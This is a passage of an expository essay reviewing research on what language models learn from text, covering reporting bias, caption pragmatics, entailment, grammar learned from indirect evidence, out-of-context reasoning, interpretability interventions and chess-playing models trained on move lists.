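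Pretraining does not require a model to correct for reporting bias. In an ordinary story written by the people in the example, the best prediction for the colour word before "banana" is green, with a probability of 61%, and a model that put yellow at 95% there would incur a larger penalty. After "Most bananas are", however, yellow is the better prediction. A model can learn both patterns, and its answer will then depend on the sentence it has to continue. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that a model's probabilities for words match the probabilities of events only if the training text reports events at their real frequencies. It proposes having the model state its estimate of the event's probability as part of its answer.

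### The colour experiments

Paik and colleagues tested whether language models learn the colours objects usually have or the colours people most often write about. They asked people to rate how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of eleven colours, then had models complete sentences such as "Most bananas are". The models were versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT released in 2019 and 2020, which were small by later standards. On the 198 objects with one typical colour, the best version of each model chose that colour between 34% and 43% of the time. Picking the colour word that most often precedes the object's name in Google Books was right 43.9% of the time. The models' rankings of the colours matched the Google Books counts more closely than they matched people's ratings. The team concluded that text-only training has a built-in limit, because nobody can remove reporting bias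 from the amount of text a model needs.

A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues tested much larger models on the same objects in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022). On the objects with one typical colour, the largest GPT-3 model scored 71% with no examples and 82.3% with five. The largest version of Google's PaLM went from 53% to 80.8%. A model can't learn the colour of a carrot from five examples about other objects, so PaLM must already have had the information, and the examples presumably clarified what kind of answer the question called for.

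The smallest GPT-3 models hadn't learned the word counts properly. As the models grew, their colour rankings at first came closer to both the counts and people's ratings. At the largest size, agreement with people rose sharply while agreement with the counts fell slightly, so the largest model had learned something the counts don't contain.

It is less clear how they learned it. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may have learned to use quantifiers such as "most", which the counts ignore, or may have memorised longer passages that give the typical colour. The counts also came from Google Books, which differs from the text the models trained on. The result shows that ordinary text can be enough to teach a model the usual colour of things, and that the 2021 conclusion was premature. It doesn't show that the models inferred the colour from hints rather than learning it from text that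 states it, such as a children's book.

By contrast, some more recent models evidently know what colour things usually are, and sometimes rely on that knowledge when they should rely on the picture. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) describes a test in which people and models named the colour they saw in pictures of objects with varying amounts of colour. When the picture contained no colour, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3.5-9B still gave the object's usual colour in 15–25% of cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and the human participants never did. The models didn't invent colours for plain shapes, which have no usual colour. However, these models can process images, so their knowledge of colour may not have come from text.

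Models trained only on text still struggle to distinguish events that people never mention because they are rare from events that people never mention because they are impossible. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) reports a test of 35 pretrained-only models, from families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, on sentences about typical, unusual and impossible events. The probabilities the models gave the sentences did not reliably distinguish impossible events from improbable ones. Someone learning chess only from records of strong players' games would have a similar difficulty identifying illegal moves, because those players hardly ever make terrible legal moves either. The results are based on sentence probabilities, and a model might do better if asked directly whether an event was possible.

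### What captions leave out

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which more text of the same kind did not make up for reporting bias. The study examined vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with captions. Its main example was OpenCLIP, which learns to match each picture with its caption. OpenCLIP was trained on LAION, a collection of up to about two billion pictures with the short descriptions that web pages attach to them.

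The team expected from Grice's maxims that four kinds of information would be scarce in captions. Somebody who posts a photograph of a cat and a dog will write "a cat and a dog", because adding that the cat is on the left would suggest that its position mattered. The same person won't count the people in a crowd, mention that there are no parrots, or note that a ball in mid-air is about to come down. The team searched LAION captions for words that express such information and checked samples by hand, since "right of" may be part of "right of way". They estimated that about 0.1% of captions included the position of one thing relative to another, 0.1% a negation, 0.2% a relation in time and 1.7% a count. By comparison, 3.2% contained the word "black".

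OpenCLIP's results followed much the same pattern, on tests where people got everything right. Its English-language versions were right 26–31% of the time when choosing among four captions that placed one household object on, under, left of or right of another, where guessing would give 25%. On negation they scored about 12–13%, half of what guessing would give, because they tended to ignore the word "not". They were close to chance on before and after. They did much better at counting, with 43–64% against a chance level of 11%, though the counting pictures came from LAION and the models may have trained on some of them.

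Kamath and colleagues then compared 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on 80 million to two billion captions. Larger models and more captions didn't help with spatial relations or time, and helped very little with negation. Counting improved, but so slowly that reaching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computation. Captions translated from other languages didn't help overall either, which suggests that people leave out much the same things in many languages.

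These results concern adding more captions of the usual kind. Several commercial models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, scored above 90% on the spatial test, though the best commercial score on negation was only 65%. The models' makers haven't published the training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from data chosen for the purpose. The paper's title is therefore too sweeping if it means that no large model can learn these things.

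Caption writers often supplied the missing information when asked for it. The team gave people the same 100 photographs with different instructions. Under the original instructions for COCO, a widely used set of captioned photographs, 2% of captions contained a negation and 2% a relation in time. When people were asked for all four kinds of information, those figures rose to 52% and 44%. When asked only for counts and positions, people gave more of those but hardly any more about time. When they had to write longer captions, they added more of what they already tended to mention. The cricothyrotomy surgeons likewise recalled much of what they had left out once an interviewer asked about it.

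The evidence that such captions would improve a model is weaker. The team could not afford to collect them at scale, so they mixed an existing set of counting questions into the training data of the model LLaVA-1.5. About 39% of the examples then involved counting, the same share their own instructions had produced. Accuracy on the counting test rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after the same amount of ordinary training data. The model was still much less accurate than people.

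### Why colour was easier to recover

Kamath and colleagues explain the difference partly by how words combine. A black shoe and a black horse look black in roughly the same way, so a model can learn the word from shoes and apply it to horses. The moments before a football match and before an exam look very little alike, so a model learns much less from a few examples of "before".

The missing facts also differ in kind. Bananas are usually yellow, and any text about bananas may contain a hint of this general fact. But if a caption doesn't mention that the cup in a particular photograph is to the left of the plate, no other text will. A model that learns from pictures needs many captions that describe the positions of things in the picture, and a set of two billion captions contains fewer of these than its size suggests.

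Captions are also an unusual kind of writing because most of them answer only the question of what the picture shows. Linguists call the question that a piece of talk or writing is meant to answer, whether stated or not, the "question under discussion". Running text nearly always has one, and it changes from paragraph to paragraph. Someone giving directions has to mention left and right, a witness has to say what happened before the crash, and someone writing a repair manual has to warn the reader what not to touch. The new instructions to annotators worked by supplying other questions, which readers, editors and opponents in an argument already supply in ordinary writing.

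Know-how involves facts of both kinds. Bread dough generally gets less sticky as the baker kneads it, and a learner might gather that from thousands of recipes and complaints even if no single writer explained it. But a baker also has to judge when a particular dough has been kneaded enough, and learning to do that takes examples that record both the state of a particular dough and what the baker did about it. If bakers write only "knead until smooth", more such recipes will add little, much as more captions added little about left and right.

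### Entailment and redundancy

Leaving out the obvious also puts information into text, because readers can learn from what writers avoid saying. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, worked this out mathematically for entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". Someone who has just written the first sentence is unlikely to add the second, since it would tell the reader nothing new, but may well add "One is orange".

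Their proof assumes speakers who follow Grice's maxims in a simplified form. Such a speaker, with beliefs *w*, produces a text *z* with a probability proportional to

exp(α · *I*(*z*; *w*) − *c*(*z*)),

where *I* is the amount of information the text gives a listener about what the speaker believes, *c* is its cost, such as its length, and α is the weight the speaker puts on being informative. Repeating a sentence adds cost and no information. Let *p*(*xy*) be the probability that a text begins with sentence *x* followed by sentence *y*, and *p*(*x*$) the probability that it consists of *x* and then stops. The theorem states that *x* entails *y* exactly when

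*p*(*xy*) / *p*(*x*$) = *p*(*yy*) / *p*(*y*$).

The right-hand side compares repeating *y* with stopping after it. Since the repetition is useless to the listener, this ratio depends only on how much effort *y* takes to say. The left-hand side compares adding *y* to *x* with stopping after *x*. If the two ratios are equal, *y* is as useless after *x* as it is after itself, so *x* had already conveyed it. Suppose, for example, that one text repeats "I have a cat" for every 20 that stop after saying it once. The equation holds if one text also adds "I have a cat" to "I have two cats" for every 20 that stop after "I have two cats". A learner can estimate all of these probabilities without knowing what a cat is.

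The theorem applies to a model that knows every probability exactly. A learner that estimated the probabilities by counting sentences would need about 10 billion sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3 trained on, to apply the test to four-word sentences, and about ten million times as much text for ten-word sentences. A model that generalises across sentences might need less. In a simulated language with seven possible utterances, a simple statistical model separated entailed from non-entailed pairs better than chance. The team later published a correction, noting that the equation can also hold when *y* almost contradicts *x*.

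Merrill and colleagues also proved a more general result, which supports the trace view less than it first appears to. If a difference in meaning changes how probable some text is, even slightly, then an ideal model's probabilities contain enough information to recover that difference. The proof gives no method for recovering it and doesn't guarantee that a computer could. It shows only that a trace exists, which is a weak claim, and whether a real learner can use the trace has to be tested.

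Two of the three tried the entailment test on real models two years later, with other colleagues. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied the formula to probabilities from models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2, using collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled. The formula distinguished entailed sentences from others well above chance, and generally did better with models that were better at predicting text. But a sentence was more likely to follow another that entailed it, when in theory it should be less likely. The original direction held only for some constructions, notably sentences with "and" and "or".

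The reason seems to be that people state the obvious more often than Grice's maxims suggest. The team took runs of six sentences from books, news, Wikipedia and customer reviews, and looked for cases where the first five entailed the sixth. After checking by hand, they found such cases in 0.24% to 1.88% of the runs, depending on the source. By a cautious calculation, speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce such a sentence less than once in 20,000. About 44% of the confirmed cases were repetitions, often for emphasis, as when a reviewer complains of finding a lemon in a beer and then repeats that it was a lemon. Another 36% were summaries or conclusions, which writers usually state after going through the evidence step by step, even though an attentive reader could have worked them out.

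When Merrill and colleagues allowed for repetition in their model of speakers, it did not explain the reversal. Allowing for explanation did better, because a conclusion is easier to take in after the reasons for it, so a writer may be more willing to state it. They present this account as preliminary because it doesn't yet explain why "and" and "or" behave differently, and because errors in the models' probabilities could also have produced the reversal. If the account is right, a program that assumed writers always avoid the obvious would have misread the evidence. Pretraining doesn't assume this, so a model can learn when people leave a conclusion unstated and when they spell it out.

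## Rules that usage follows and nobody states

English speakers accept "a beautiful five days in Texas" but not "a five beautiful days in Texas". They also reject "a blue five pencils", which has the same word order as the first phrase. Few people could explain either reaction. Grammar may be the clearest case of know-how that nearly all adults have but hardly any can state. The rules linguists write down are abridgments in Oakeshott's sense, drawn from what people already say and write.

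Many linguists and philosophers think speakers know these rules even though they don't state them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* quotes Alex Barber's version of this view, that ordinary speakers have knowledge of "a complex system of rules or principles of language", and notes that some people disagree. Whether or not "knowledge" is the right word, speakers' ability to follow the rules is easy to test, because they can judge sentences they have never seen before.

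Researchers can also test the trace view unusually directly with grammar. They can delete the examples of a rule from a corpus, train a new model on the rest, and see how much of the rule it still follows.

### How prediction rewards an unstated rule

"The keys to the cabinet" continues with "are" and "The key to the cabinets" continues with "is", because the verb agrees with its subject rather than the nearest noun. Suppose one model predicts the verb from the nearest noun and another predicts it from the subject. After "The keys to the cabinet", the nearest-noun model might give "are" a probability of 1/8, for a penalty of 3 bits, while the subject model might give it 7/8, for a penalty of about 0.2 bits. The subject model's penalty is about 2.8 bits lower on that one word. The difference is the same after "The key to the cabinets", where the nearest-noun model favors "are" over "is".

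A language model can learn to match a verb to its subject or to the nearest noun. Most sentences don't distinguish these habits. In "The keys are on the table", the nearest noun is the subject, so a model can do well for a long time by matching the nearest noun, and may keep doing so if the corpus has too few sentences that penalise it. Each sentence in which the subject and the nearest noun differ in number trains the model a little further towards matching the subject, even if no sentence in the corpus mentions agreement.

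Researchers use the same kind of pair to test trained models. They take two sentences that differ in one respect, only one of them grammatical, and check which one the model assigns a higher probability. The model doesn't have to explain its choice, so the test measures only whether the model can follow the rule.

Large models do well on such tests, but their corpora include grammar books, language courses and forums where learners ask whether to write "is" or "are". A defender of the residue view could say that the models learned grammar from these. Training small models on small corpora with little or no such material would test this explanation.

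### "A beautiful five days"

In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which put an adjective and a number between "a" and a plural noun. Their corpus had 100 million words, roughly the amount of language a person might meet while growing up, and contained 2,448 of these phrases, in about 0.02% of its utterances. They trained some models on the whole corpus and others on a version without those utterances, repeating other text so that every model saw the same number of words.

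The test used 2,027 sentences from outside the corpus that people had rated clearly acceptable. A model had to score the correct phrase higher than four spoiled versions. For "a whopping ninety pages", these would be "a ninety whopping pages", "whopping ninety pages", "a ninety pages" and "a whopping pages". Guessing would get all four comparisons right 6.25% of the time. The scoring corrected for how common the individual words were.

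Models trained on the whole corpus were right about 70% of the time, and models that had never seen the construction were right 47% of the time, about a third less often. Simple programs that count runs of two or four words scored zero even with the whole corpus. The models that had never seen the construction also rated phrases like "a blue five pencils" poorly, as people do.

The search may have missed some examples. It had found 17 of 18 in a sample checked by hand, but Misra and Mahowald allowed for as many as 300 misses. To test whether so few could teach a model a word order, they planted 300 phrases in a scrambled order, such as "ninety whopping a pages", in the training text. The phrases made almost no difference. In another control, they replaced all 2,448 real phrases with scrambled ones. Models trained on this text were right only 37% of the time on the scrambled order, despite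 thousands of examples. Models did better on the real construction without having been trained on any examples of it, presumably because it fits the rest of English.

The scrambled phrases also help answer the objection about grammar books. No grammar describes "ninety whopping a pages", so the models' 37% must have come from usage. Llama 2's corpus was thousands of times larger, with plenty of room for grammar books, yet the model scored only 83% on the real construction, about 13 points more than the small models (the scoring differed slightly). A stray remark about grammar may well remain in 100 million words, but it is a poor explanation for most of what these models could do.

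To find out where the 47% came from, Misra and Mahowald also deleted constructions they thought were related. English treats a plural quantity as one thing in "a few days" and "five miles is a long way to go", and the corpus had about 63,000 such sentences. Removing them along with the original construction made the test phrases about 36.5% less likely on average. Removing a larger amount of random text had a much smaller effect. Removing phrases like "the usual forty dollars", which look more like the missing construction, made little difference.

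Part of the models' success came from learning which words tend to follow "a". In this corpus, adjectives follow "a" or "an" nearly 15 times as often as numbers do, which by itself favours "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days". When Misra and Mahowald evened out those frequencies, the models' scores fell substantially, as did the scores of a program that only counts four-word sequences. The models had therefore learned this simpler pattern as well as something about quantities. Human speakers may also rely on both, but this experiment can't show whether they do.

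It also tested only form, which is easier to learn than meaning, and using a construction well requires knowing what it means. Competent speakers put the harder thing after "let alone", as in "He can't boil an egg, let alone make a soufflé". *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) found that models trained on a human-sized corpus learned the construction's form but not its meaning. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) argues that models can learn the meaning of such constructions too, though it notes that smaller models have often failed to.

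### Which sentences supply the missing evidence

*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports similar results for a wide range of English constructions. When a construction was removed from the training text, small models' accuracy on it generally fell only slightly. Other sentences must therefore carry evidence about the missing construction, but the experiments did not show which ones.

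Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained five small models on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and studied 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they scored the training sentences using influence functions, a method that others have used to trace which documents help models reason through procedures. A sentence scores highly if learning from it changes the model in a direction that would also improve its choices on the test pairs. They set aside all sentences that showed the pattern directly, deleted the 60,000 most influential of the rest and trained the models again.

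Deleting the sentences chosen for a pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern more than deleting 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency did. This held for all 15 patterns in all five models, with a median extra loss of about 12 percentage points. Removing the set chosen for one pattern typically lowered accuracy on another by only 0.3 points, so the chosen sentences weren't simply good general training material.

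One test checks whether a model gives "themselves" a higher probability than "itself" in the program-generated sentence "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". This is difficult because the singular "some couch" comes between "patients" and the pronoun. An influential training sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the right pronoun but no clause between it and the noun it refers to. Where Dai and colleagues could measure this, the influential sentences met the structural conditions of the pattern at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences.

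However, Dai and colleagues didn't check by hand how many direct examples had slipped past their filters. The largest losses also tended to occur where the models were already weak. On one such pattern, the original models chose correctly only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so it is doubtful that they had learned the rule in the first place.

Oba and colleagues (2024) got a more negative result with a different experimental design. In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, they put made-up words into the training text, then tested how models used them. Models learned from sentences that showed a word in the tested pattern, such as before "loves herself", but not from sentences that only implied how it should behave. *Under the Influence* (2026) therefore asks whether models in the removal experiments really generalised or only learned from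 evidence that the filters missed.

Leftover examples probably don't explain Misra and Mahowald's result, given the 300 planted phrases. The two designs also set different tasks. A made-up word appears only in the sentences the researchers insert, whereas tens of thousands of ordinary sentences give evidence of how English treats quantities. Models may be poor at working out a new word from a few hints but good at extending a pattern that the whole corpus supports. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) found that deleting direct examples had limited effects, but these varied with the construction and the type of model, and deletion sometimes helped.

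### A city worked out from distances

Scattered evidence can also imply a fact that no text states. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could work out such a fact during training. The researchers gave five real cities labels such as "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on about 5,000 statements for each, giving its distance and direction from known cities. One statement put City 50337 at 16,900 km from Sydney. One distance places a city on a circle, a second narrows its location to at most two points, and a third normally decides between them. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so that no single statement would reveal the city's location.

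When asked which city the label stood for, the trained models correctly answered Paris 56% of the time on average, compared with 20% for a random choice among the five cities. In a multiple-choice question about what people eat there, with foods from neighbouring countries as the wrong answers, they gave the right food a 57% probability. None of the training examples mentioned food or named the labelled cities.

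The other tasks had mixed results. Models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could often write out the arithmetic rule behind them, such as "add 14", but struggled with more complicated rules. When the examples came from an unlabelled mixture of two rules, the models did better than chance but poorly. In another task, models trained on the outcomes of coin flips had to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time. The team could identify the right coin from the probabilities stated by 22 of 24 trained versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight of GPT-4. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the team compared them. Both models are now old, so these failure rates are a poor guide to what current models can do.

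The models had worked this out in training rather than when asked. When GPT-3.5 was instead given up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt and had to answer without writing out its reasoning, it essentially failed at the cities and coins. The team repeated one task, inferring hidden values from sums, on Meta's Llama 3 with similar results. Later work extended the finding to behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes experiments in which models trained to pick risky options called themselves risky when asked. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can also use facts stated earlier in training to interpret examples, which somewhat resembles Ryle's mixture of examples and precepts.

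These models could sometimes state a rule they had picked up from instances, which Ryle's boy at the chessboard could not do. That counts against the idea that a learner who sees only instances of a rule can never state it. But in the city experiment, GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris is and what people eat there, presumably much of it from texts that say so, and only had to connect a new label to that information. It was also given thousands of statements on one subject, with nothing irrelevant among them. Treutlein and colleagues note that evidence in an ordinary corpus would be more mixed, which could make the inference harder, although the greater variety might also help.

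### Davies's definition of tacit knowledge

A model that handles new sentences correctly might be applying one rule or relying on many separate habits that together give the same answers. In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a definition of tacit knowledge that distinguishes the two: a system tacitly knows a rule if a single internal cause operates in all the cases the rule covers. The system doesn't have to contain a written statement of the rule, but it must do more than behave as the rule requires. This definition is narrower than Polanyi's use of the term.

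Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, relates the definition to an objection by the philosopher W. V. Quine. Different sets of rules can fit the same behaviour, so it is hard to tell which set a system is following when it doesn't state its rules. The nearest-noun habit and the subject rule, for example, agree on most sentences. On Davies's account, an investigator can find out by interfering with the system. If one cause produces all the cases, changing it will change them all together, but if the system has memorised each case separately, changing one will leave the others as they were.

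Davies argued that neural networks don't meet this definition. For one cause to handle every case, the cases must share a physical feature that triggers it, as a coin of the right size triggers a vending machine. But a neural network represents a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern changes with the context. "Coffee" in "a cup of coffee" produces a somewhat different pattern from "coffee" in "drinking coffee". Without a shared feature, nothing guarantees that the same cause will handle both.

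Budding replies that the shared feature needn't be identical. Language models represent words as long lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings have similar lists. Budding argues that similar inputs can therefore set off the same processing, which is all Davies's requirement was meant to ensure. This seems a reasonable repair, but it weakens the argument in one respect, because similar representations make a common cause possible without guaranteeing it. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model has one.

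The article's experimental evidence is a single case study, and it concerns facts rather than grammar. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues altered one layer of a model called GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then usually gave the new answer to reworded questions too, while its answers about other things mostly stayed the same. Budding takes this as a sign that the answers about the tower have a common cause, but acknowledges problems. Some edits didn't change the answers to reworded questions, or also changed answers about other facts. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits in other places worked about as well, so the method may not locate the cause it is meant to find. In a doctoral thesis, *What do language models know when they know language?* (2025), Budding assesses two such methods and calls the evidence for at least one of them "convincing, albeit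 preliminary".

That only weakly supports a general claim about rules, because the rewordings of one fact about the Eiffel Tower all concern the same tower, while a rule of grammar covers an unlimited number of sentences about anything.

### One cause or many

Other researchers have run the experiment on grammar, though mostly without Davies in mind. A sentence can end after "The man knows who the teacher liked", but "The man knows that the teacher liked" needs an object such as "her". Linguists say that "who" fills the gap after "liked", and the same relation appears in relative clauses, in questions and in sentences such as "It was the man that the boss scared". Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, recorded the activity of one component of a model as the model processed one sentence of such a pair, copied that activity into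 the processing of the other, and measured how much the prediction shifted. Across seven constructions, the same few components accounted for most of the effect.

Boguraev and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by another method in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025). *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) reports that they found common constructions, such as questions, contributed more to the shared mechanism than rare ones did. One would expect this if models learn rare constructions partly from common ones, as Misra and Mahowald's deletions suggested.

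Kumon and Yanaka found no such common mechanism for "any" and "ever", which need a suitable setting such as a negation or a question. "No student liked any" is a good start to a sentence, but "The student liked any" is not. Different components of the models mattered in different settings. By Davies's definition, then, these models tacitly know a rule about gaps but don't know one rule that covers "any" in all these settings. Linguists disagree about whether one rule covers all the uses of "any", so the models may lack a common mechanism because English lacks a common rule.

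Even where researchers find a common cause, it may not be the only one. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) identified the 1% of units in each of seven models that responded most strongly to each of 67 grammatical patterns. Different kinds of agreement, such as "the keys are" and "these keys", relied on overlapping sets of units. Switching off a pattern's units lowered accuracy on it by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points for random units. The loss was 20.9 points in a Gemma model but 0.8 in a DeepSeek model. If those units were the whole cause, accuracy should have fallen much closer to guessing. Budding's conclusion therefore looks plausible for some rules in some models, and the experiments on gaps support it better than the case study in the article.

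### Why grammar is a special case

Every text is a sample of written language, whatever it is about. Even a recipe, which only describes cooking, shows directly how English verbs agree with their subjects. Usage also shows some social norms, such as when to call a stranger by first name, but writing contains far fewer direct samples of most practices than of grammar.

This matters for the removal experiments because Misra and Mahowald's models could make up for missing phrases such as "a beautiful five days" with other pieces of English, such as "a few days" and "five miles is a long way to go". A model trained on a corpus with no passages about kneading could learn from passages about mixing and baking instead, but those would only be more descriptions of what bakers do with their hands.

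## Texts that record skilled work as it happens

Some people do their work in words or symbols and leave behind a text that records the work itself, whereas a recipe only describes what a cook's hands did. Chess players leave lists of moves, support staff leave chat logs, and online tutors leave transcripts. Hardly any of this text explains how to do the work. Researchers have used all three kinds to study how much of the skill a learner can recover from such records.

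### How move lists teach the rules of chess

For *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a small language model, with 50 million adjustable numbers, on 16 million games that people had played on Lichess, a free chess website. The model received each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and was trained only to predict the next character, without being given a board, the rules or any sentences about chess.

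After training, 99.8% of the model's moves were legal. It scored 64%, counting draws as half, against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, which plays at a rating of about 1300. (Ratings estimate a player's strength from past results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91%.) In a random sample of 100 of the model's games, every game had diverged from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the model wasn't replaying games from memory.

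Suppose the record of a chess game has reached "N", for a knight move, and the next character is the letter of the file the knight moves to, from a to h. A model with no information about where the knights are must spread its probability over eight letters, for a penalty of 3 bits. If the knights can reach only two files, a model that tracks them can divide its probability between two letters, for a penalty of 1 bit. In the opening, a model can predict well from memory, because many games start the same way. Later, nearly every position is new, and a model can keep predicting well only if it tracks where the pieces are.

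Karvonen looked for signs of this with linear probes, which are simple formulas that guess what stands on a particular square from the activity inside the model. Karvonen fitted probes for all 64 squares on 10,000 new games and tested them on another 10,000. They were right about 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for probes fitted to an untrained model.

A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Karvonen also edited the model's activity. He chose a piece the model was about to move and subtracted the pattern that represented it, leaving the list of moves unchanged. If the model relied on that pattern, its next moves should have been legal on a board without the piece. They were legal on that board 92% of the time, compared with about 41% without the edit. Testing for tacit knowledge under Davies's definition requires this kind of intervention, and the result suggests that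 many moves depend on one internal record of the board. The edits also blurred the model's record of where some other pieces were.

The model had also learned to estimate the players' skill, although the text didn't include their ratings. A probe distinguished White players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with about 90% accuracy, compared with 69% for an untrained model. Strong and weak players make different moves, so estimating their skill helps a model predict those moves. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) points out that this kind of training rewards a model for matching the moves people made rather than for winning.

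This can hide some of a model's skill. When Karvonen started games with 20 random moves, the model's score against Stockfish fell from about 70% to 17%. Such games look like the work of terrible players, and the probe classified 99.4% of them as low-skill. Karvonen then took the average difference in the model's activity between games by strong and weak players and added it to the model's activity, which raised the score to 43%. Some of the original fall must have come from the strange positions, but the model had evidently been playing worse than it could. A language model that gives a poor answer may likewise be continuing the text as a poor writer would, even though it learned something better from its corpus.

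Karvonen didn't compare the model with one that had learned only from maxims, but *CHSM8* (2026) provides a rough substitute. CHSM8, a newer chess model trained by prediction alone, won its match against ChessGPT-base, a language model 13 times its size that had trained on chess books and forum posts as well as games. The two models differ in other ways, so the match doesn't measure how much the books helped, but the books clearly didn't help enough to make up for those differences. The developers also trained a separate version of CHSM8 on the moves of each of 14 top players. For 13 of them, this made the model better at predicting the player's moves in new games, though by 3.2 percentage points at most. Move lists therefore seem to carry a little of each player's personal style as well.

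### Outplaying the players in the records

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that a model that imitates weak players can play much better than they do. They trained models like Karvonen's on Lichess games, using only players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models trained on the two weaker groups both reached a rating of roughly 1500.

They did so only when the program choosing the moves used a low "temperature". At a temperature of 1, the program picks each move with the probability the model gives it. At any other temperature τ, the usual method is to raise each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescale them to add up to 1. Low temperatures therefore favour the moves that were already most probable, and close to zero the program almost always picks the top one.

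In an invented example, three players face the same position. Each finds the good move 40% of the time and otherwise makes a mistake the other two never make.

| | Good move | Mistake A | Mistake B | Mistake C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Player 2 | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Player 3 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Model, τ = 1 | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Model, τ = 0.5 | 57% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
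| Model, τ = 0.25 | 84% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A model that has learned from all three players gives each move the average of their probabilities. At τ = 1 it is right 40% of the time, the same as each player. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model sampling at this temperature cannot beat the best of its sources, because its expected result is the average of theirs. Sampling at a lower temperature works like a vote, favoring the move with the highest average probability. That is the good move, because the players agree on it and split the rest of their probability among three mistakes.

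If all three players prefer the same mistake, lowering the temperature makes the model worse than any of them. It finds the good move 40% of the time at τ = 1, 31% at τ = 0.5 and 16% at τ = 0.25. If only two of them share a mistake, that mistake and the good move are tied at 40%. Lowering the temperature also makes the model less likely to play a brilliant sacrifice that one player in twenty would consider. Merging the surgeons' accounts had the same limit, since it helped only where they had forgotten different things.

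Zhang and colleagues also prove that a model can surpass a single player whose mistakes are random, or a group whose members each play well in different kinds of position and at random in the rest. In real games, lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly 0 raised the model's chance of winning by an average of about 2 percentage points per move, as estimated by Stockfish. The gain was over 5 points in some positions and much smaller in many others. One would expect this pattern if the main benefit comes from avoiding occasional blunders.

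The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. Stronger players may be limited by shared gaps in understanding, which a vote among them would not correct. The team found some support for this, as players' choices in common positions varied less in the datasets that included stronger players. This evidence is weak because it comes from only three datasets and leaves out most of the middlegame, where positions rarely recur. Stronger players may also agree more because they are more often right.

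A large record of practice can therefore hold more skill than any of the people who produced it, at least where their errors differ. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors gives no evidence of solutions that a human expert couldn't have found. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this removal of errors "skill denoising". They distinguish it from "skill selection", in which a model draws on different sources' strengths, and "skill generalization", in which it extends what they knew. In their experiments with simulated experts, more diverse data helped models surpass their sources.

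### What tutors did and what they said they did

Most skilled work in words has no winner, as chess does. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) studied maths tutoring, where they could compare what experts did with the experts' own account of it.

An earlier team had collected 700 online exchanges between tutors and children in grades one to five. Each exchange ended with a child's mistake and a novice tutor's reply, and the team had asked experienced maths teachers to write the reply they would have given. In one exchange, a child answered that Mike, who had 4 cookies and ate 3, had 10 left. The novice said it was a good try and awarded a point for responding. The expert also praised the attempt, but suggested drawing 4 cookies and erasing the 3 that Mike ate.

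The earlier team had also interviewed four expert tutors, using cognitive task analysis as the surgical researchers did, and turned their answers into a three-step method. The tutor works out what type of error the child has made, chooses a strategy, and identifies the intention behind that strategy, with a list of options at each step.

Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the exchanges to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked it to set out the decisions that expert teachers make before replying. It produced a guide, typically of about eight steps, such as acknowledging the child's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote one guide without seeing any exchanges and a second that was based on the exchanges and limited to three steps.

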